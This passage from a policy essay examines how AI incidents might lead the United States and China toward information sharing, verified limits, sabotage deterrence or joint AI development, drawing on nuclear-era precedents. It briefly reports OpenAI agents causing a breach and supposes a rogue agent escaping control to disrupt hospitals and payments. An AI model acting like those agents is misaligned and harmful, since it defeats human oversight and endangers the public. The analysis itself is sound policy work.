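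When a developer is the victim, for example because foreign spies have stolen its model or misused its product, politicians have less reason to distrust its account. It can ask the government for help with security, tighter export controls or action against the foreign state, and most of the burden would fall on others. The company may still face scrutiny, as Anthropic did when Congress questioned it about the 2025 hacking campaign.

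A terrorist attack that used a rival's open-weight model would divide the industry most sharply. Developers of closed models could support restrictions that would not apply to them, while makers of open models would try to limit the blame to one product or to Chinese companies. This disagreement was already visible in the summer of 2026. Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open models and published its own position three days later, according to Willison (2026). It said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but it wanted action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Such action would mainly affect companies trying to catch up.

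AI developers would probably have less influence after a market crash. Financial regulators would ask banks, exchanges and trading firms what happened. Those companies have their own lobbyists and long experience of opposing rules on trading software.

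## Which incidents could lead states to pool AI development

Many people who want to slow AI down favor an agreement between states, because a law that binds only American developers leaves Chinese ones free to continue. The most ambitious kind of agreement is pooling, in which states jointly control frontier AI development. Most of what governments call AI cooperation is much more modest.

### Steps towards pooling

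Two rival states can share information about AI dangers, agree limits, verify that both sides keep to them, or develop AI jointly:

| | What each state must do | What it risks | The United States and China by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing information** | Name a contact, agree what to report and send warnings | Revealing a weakness or a new ability | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
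| **Agreeing limits** | Give up something it could otherwise do | Falling behind if the other side cheats | A principle on military decisions, by the American account |
| **Verifying limits** | Let outsiders inspect data centres or monitor chips | Exposing commercial and military secrets | No publicly known arrangement |
| **Joint development** | Share researchers, chips, model weights and decisions about their use | Teaching a rival things it can use if the project breaks up | No publicly known plan |

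Limits are easier to reverse than a joint project, because a state that leaves a treaty limiting AI training can resume roughly where it stopped, while one that leaves a joint laboratory keeps everything its researchers learned there. Rivals would therefore probably want verified limits before pooling their work. Close allies can skip verification. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed to combine their work on the atomic bomb, with Canada's help, without inspecting one another.

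### The Trump–Xi understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The official American text on the September visit, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), sets up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), contains the same two commitments, neither of which limits what either country may build.

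*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

Within about two days of the main talks, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. His remark is consistent with the agreement, because two countries can warn each other about accidents while both develop AI as fast as they can. But it rules out, for now, an American offer to limit development.

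It is hard to tell how far the OpenAI incidents caused the understanding. A channel for incidents would be useful for dealing with a rogue agent, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, two months after the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI did not disclose its agents' behaviour on government websites until 25 September, too late to influence the main talks, and the fact sheet's passage on AI does not mention any incident.

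Both governments had also discussed AI before the breach. American and Chinese officials held talks on its risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for shared governance rules on 17 July 2026, four days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the breach. The incidents probably made an existing idea more urgent and may explain why the two sides chose a channel specifically for incidents.

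In a speech before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a person's involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Verifying the agreement would be very difficult, because each country would have to let the other examine how its armed forces make decisions.

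Accounts differ on what else the leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on managing AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In a joint declaration the same day, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI.

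Rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent, who had negotiated the incident channel, said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### A halt, a joint laboratory or an alliance

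The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from a team at MIRI that includes Barnett. It contains a draft treaty to stop work towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The halt could last decades, until researchers knew how to build such AI safely.

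The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold for presumed systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is well below the frontier, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

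To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would first locate the chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Owners would then move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition could impose export controls and sanctions on countries that refused to join, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

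Scher and colleagues want a worldwide agreement because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. A halt by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too high, since Raschka found a smaller gap in December 2026.

The draft's weakest part is its ban on research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on better algorithms. A few people can do this work without a large data centre, so counting chips may not reveal it, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also accept that governments did not yet have the political will for the plan.

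A milder plan would let development continue. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and be open about everything except their model weights. The plan would avoid concentrating power in one organisation, but inspectors would have to tell slow progress from fast, which is harder than confirming that training has stopped.

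*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes an international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else, though work on less general AI could continue. CERN, which supporters of a joint laboratory often cite as a comparison, publishes its results, does no military work and leaves its members free to run their own laboratories. An AI laboratory with a monopoly would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and it would have to keep its models' weights secret, decide who could use them for military purposes and stop its members from competing with it.

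An alliance is politically easier because it leaves out the main rival. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested one in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. The members would not have to run a joint project, since each country could keep its own companies.

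The research group Forethought considered Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, as a model for pooling AI development. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Its partners accepted a minority position because they gained a share in a system they could not easily have built themselves. In 1971, however, the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik. An AI alliance without China could similarly lead to two large projects racing each other.

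### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to prevent a race without states pooling AI development. If one state seems about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and could eventually bomb the data centre. Because each state expects sabotage, none tries for sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

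The threat of sabotage deters a state from trying to build superintelligence only if sabotage succeeds often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 50 to the state and an attempt to build it costs 10. If rivals stop 90 per cent of attempts, the expected benefit is 5, so an attempt isn't worthwhile. If they stop 70 per cent, it is 15, so the state should try. In this example, rivals must stop more than 80 per cent of attempts to deter the state.

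States may not be able to detect and stop a rival's AI project in time. A developer could spread its training over many sites, or make its breakthrough through better algorithms that spies do not notice. Rivals would also have to agree roughly how much progress should trigger an attack. A state that misjudged this could bomb a harmless project and start a war.

Deterrence has the advantage over pooling of needing no treaty and little trust. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless favour more transparency between rivals, including inspections, because a state that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to attack. The MIRI treaty would also permit its members to disrupt a dangerous project. The two plans share some tools, but MIRI would use sabotage to enforce an agreed halt, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to keep developing AI under the threat of sabotage. Neither threat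 does much to prevent an accident in a laboratory that everyone considers too far behind to be worth attacking.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried before to put a clearly dangerous technology under joint control. By 1946 the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed well over 100,000 people. That March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines, own the plants that could make bomb material and do its own research. The committee thought inspecting national programmes would fail because inspectors would always know less than the scientists they were watching. If the authority alone were allowed to do dangerous work, anyone else who did it would plainly be breaking the rules.

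The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto.

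In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union and went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Both governments understood the danger, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in the new authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before it could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making its own. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, and the Soviet Union continued its programme, which had benefited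 from spies inside the American one.

The dispute over who should go first would return in any negotiation on AI. The country in the lead would want inspections before it slowed down, and the country behind would fear a freeze that preserved its rival's advantage. In 1946 each side mainly feared the other's bombs, so building its own was a reasonable defence. Agreement on AI could be easier because a system that escaped human control could harm the country that made it, and building another would not protect anyone from it. How much this difference helps depends on whether governments believe in the danger, and the four incidents would affect that belief in different ways.

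### How each incident could lead to pooling

Terrorist misuse of an open-weight model would give the United States and China a common enemy. They could best cooperate by promising not to let developers publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability. This limit is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a company has offered a model for download. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

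The main obstacle is that a ban on publishing weights would still let each country develop secret models, just as the superpowers in the same precedent kept their own arsenals and went on competing. Joint development would add little protection against terrorists. A government might even take control of its country's most capable models, arguing that its security agencies could guard the weights better than a company, creating a national monopoly. China's support for open models would be another obstacle, as would American anger if the terrorists had used a Chinese one.

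An incident involving a rogue AI agent would give states the strongest reason to pool development, because the danger comes from developing AI, and each government has to worry about its own laboratories as well as its rival's. As in the earlier numerical example, a frightening enough accident could make pooling worthwhile despite the risk of cheating. Joint control would also make developers more willing to pause, because they would no longer fear losing a lead.

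But both governments would have to reach this conclusion, and an accident in one country may not convince the other. After the July breach, Chinese officials could reasonably have decided that OpenAI was careless and that their own companies would do better. To convince them otherwise, the United States might have to reveal what its best models can do. A frightened government can also nationalise a laboratory under its own laws, without a treaty, and might then continue the race, believing its own scientists would be more careful. So far, the OpenAI incidents have been followed by a warning channel, which is closer to the Chernobyl conventions than to shared control.

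After a cyberattack by another state, the best way to pool AI development would be with allies. They would already be sharing intelligence about the attacker, and some play a key role in making advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential machines for producing them, and Taiwanese factories make most of the chips. A shared project would give these countries access to models they could not build alone and give the United States more control over the supply chain.

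The United States might still prefer a monopoly to pooling AI development. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, although the two countries had built the bomb together. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 similarly applied to citizens of allied countries.

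A state is least likely to pool AI development with the state that attacked it. The 2015 understanding on commercial espionage shows that pressure can lead a rival to promise restraint, but a state that has just caught a rival in its networks would be reluctant to invite that rival's scientists into its laboratories. Bessent's remark about Chinese models and cyberattacks suggests that American officials would instead try to increase their lead.

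A crash driven by AI trading would bring financial regulators together, since they already have international bodies and common standards. They might share data on trading agents or agree on when to halt trading. Neither step requires governments to control how companies train AI, and a crash would also give a government little reason to create a national monopoly. A crash is most likely to lead to joint development indirectly, by leaving AI companies unable to raise money. Some governments might then pay for research together because none could afford it alone. Cost was one reason 12 European countries founded CERN in 1954. But smaller countries are the most likely to do this, and the United States and China could still fund their own projects.

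### Incidents that harm both powers

A rogue agent that harmed both the United States and China would remove some of these obstacles. Suppose someone runs a Chinese open-weight model as an agent on rented American servers, and the agent escapes control and disrupts hospitals and payments in both countries. The Chinese developer would know how it trained the model, and the American cloud company would have records of what the agent did. Each government would need the other's evidence, and neither could easily put all the blame on the other. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises considered cooperation with China vital in a similar emergency.

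Shared harm may not lead states to pool AI development if one government is clearly at fault. The United States punished Russia for the NotPetya attack of 2017 even though it also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. If a state lost control of an AI cyberweapon, the victims would probably respond the same way, even if the state had also harmed itself.

The order in which facts emerged would also matter. If each government at first mistook the agent for a cyberattack by the other, they might retaliate before they learned the truth, but if they discovered the mistake in time, the scare could make cooperation more attractive. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Eight months later they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere,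 in space and under water.

The treaty did not cover underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both could detect most of the banned tests from a distance. A similar agreement on AI would probably begin with large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are visible to satellites, and leave out research on algorithms. Joint development could become attractive later, for the reason Acheson and Lilienthal gave, if the two governments found they could not monitor each other's researchers without working alongside them.
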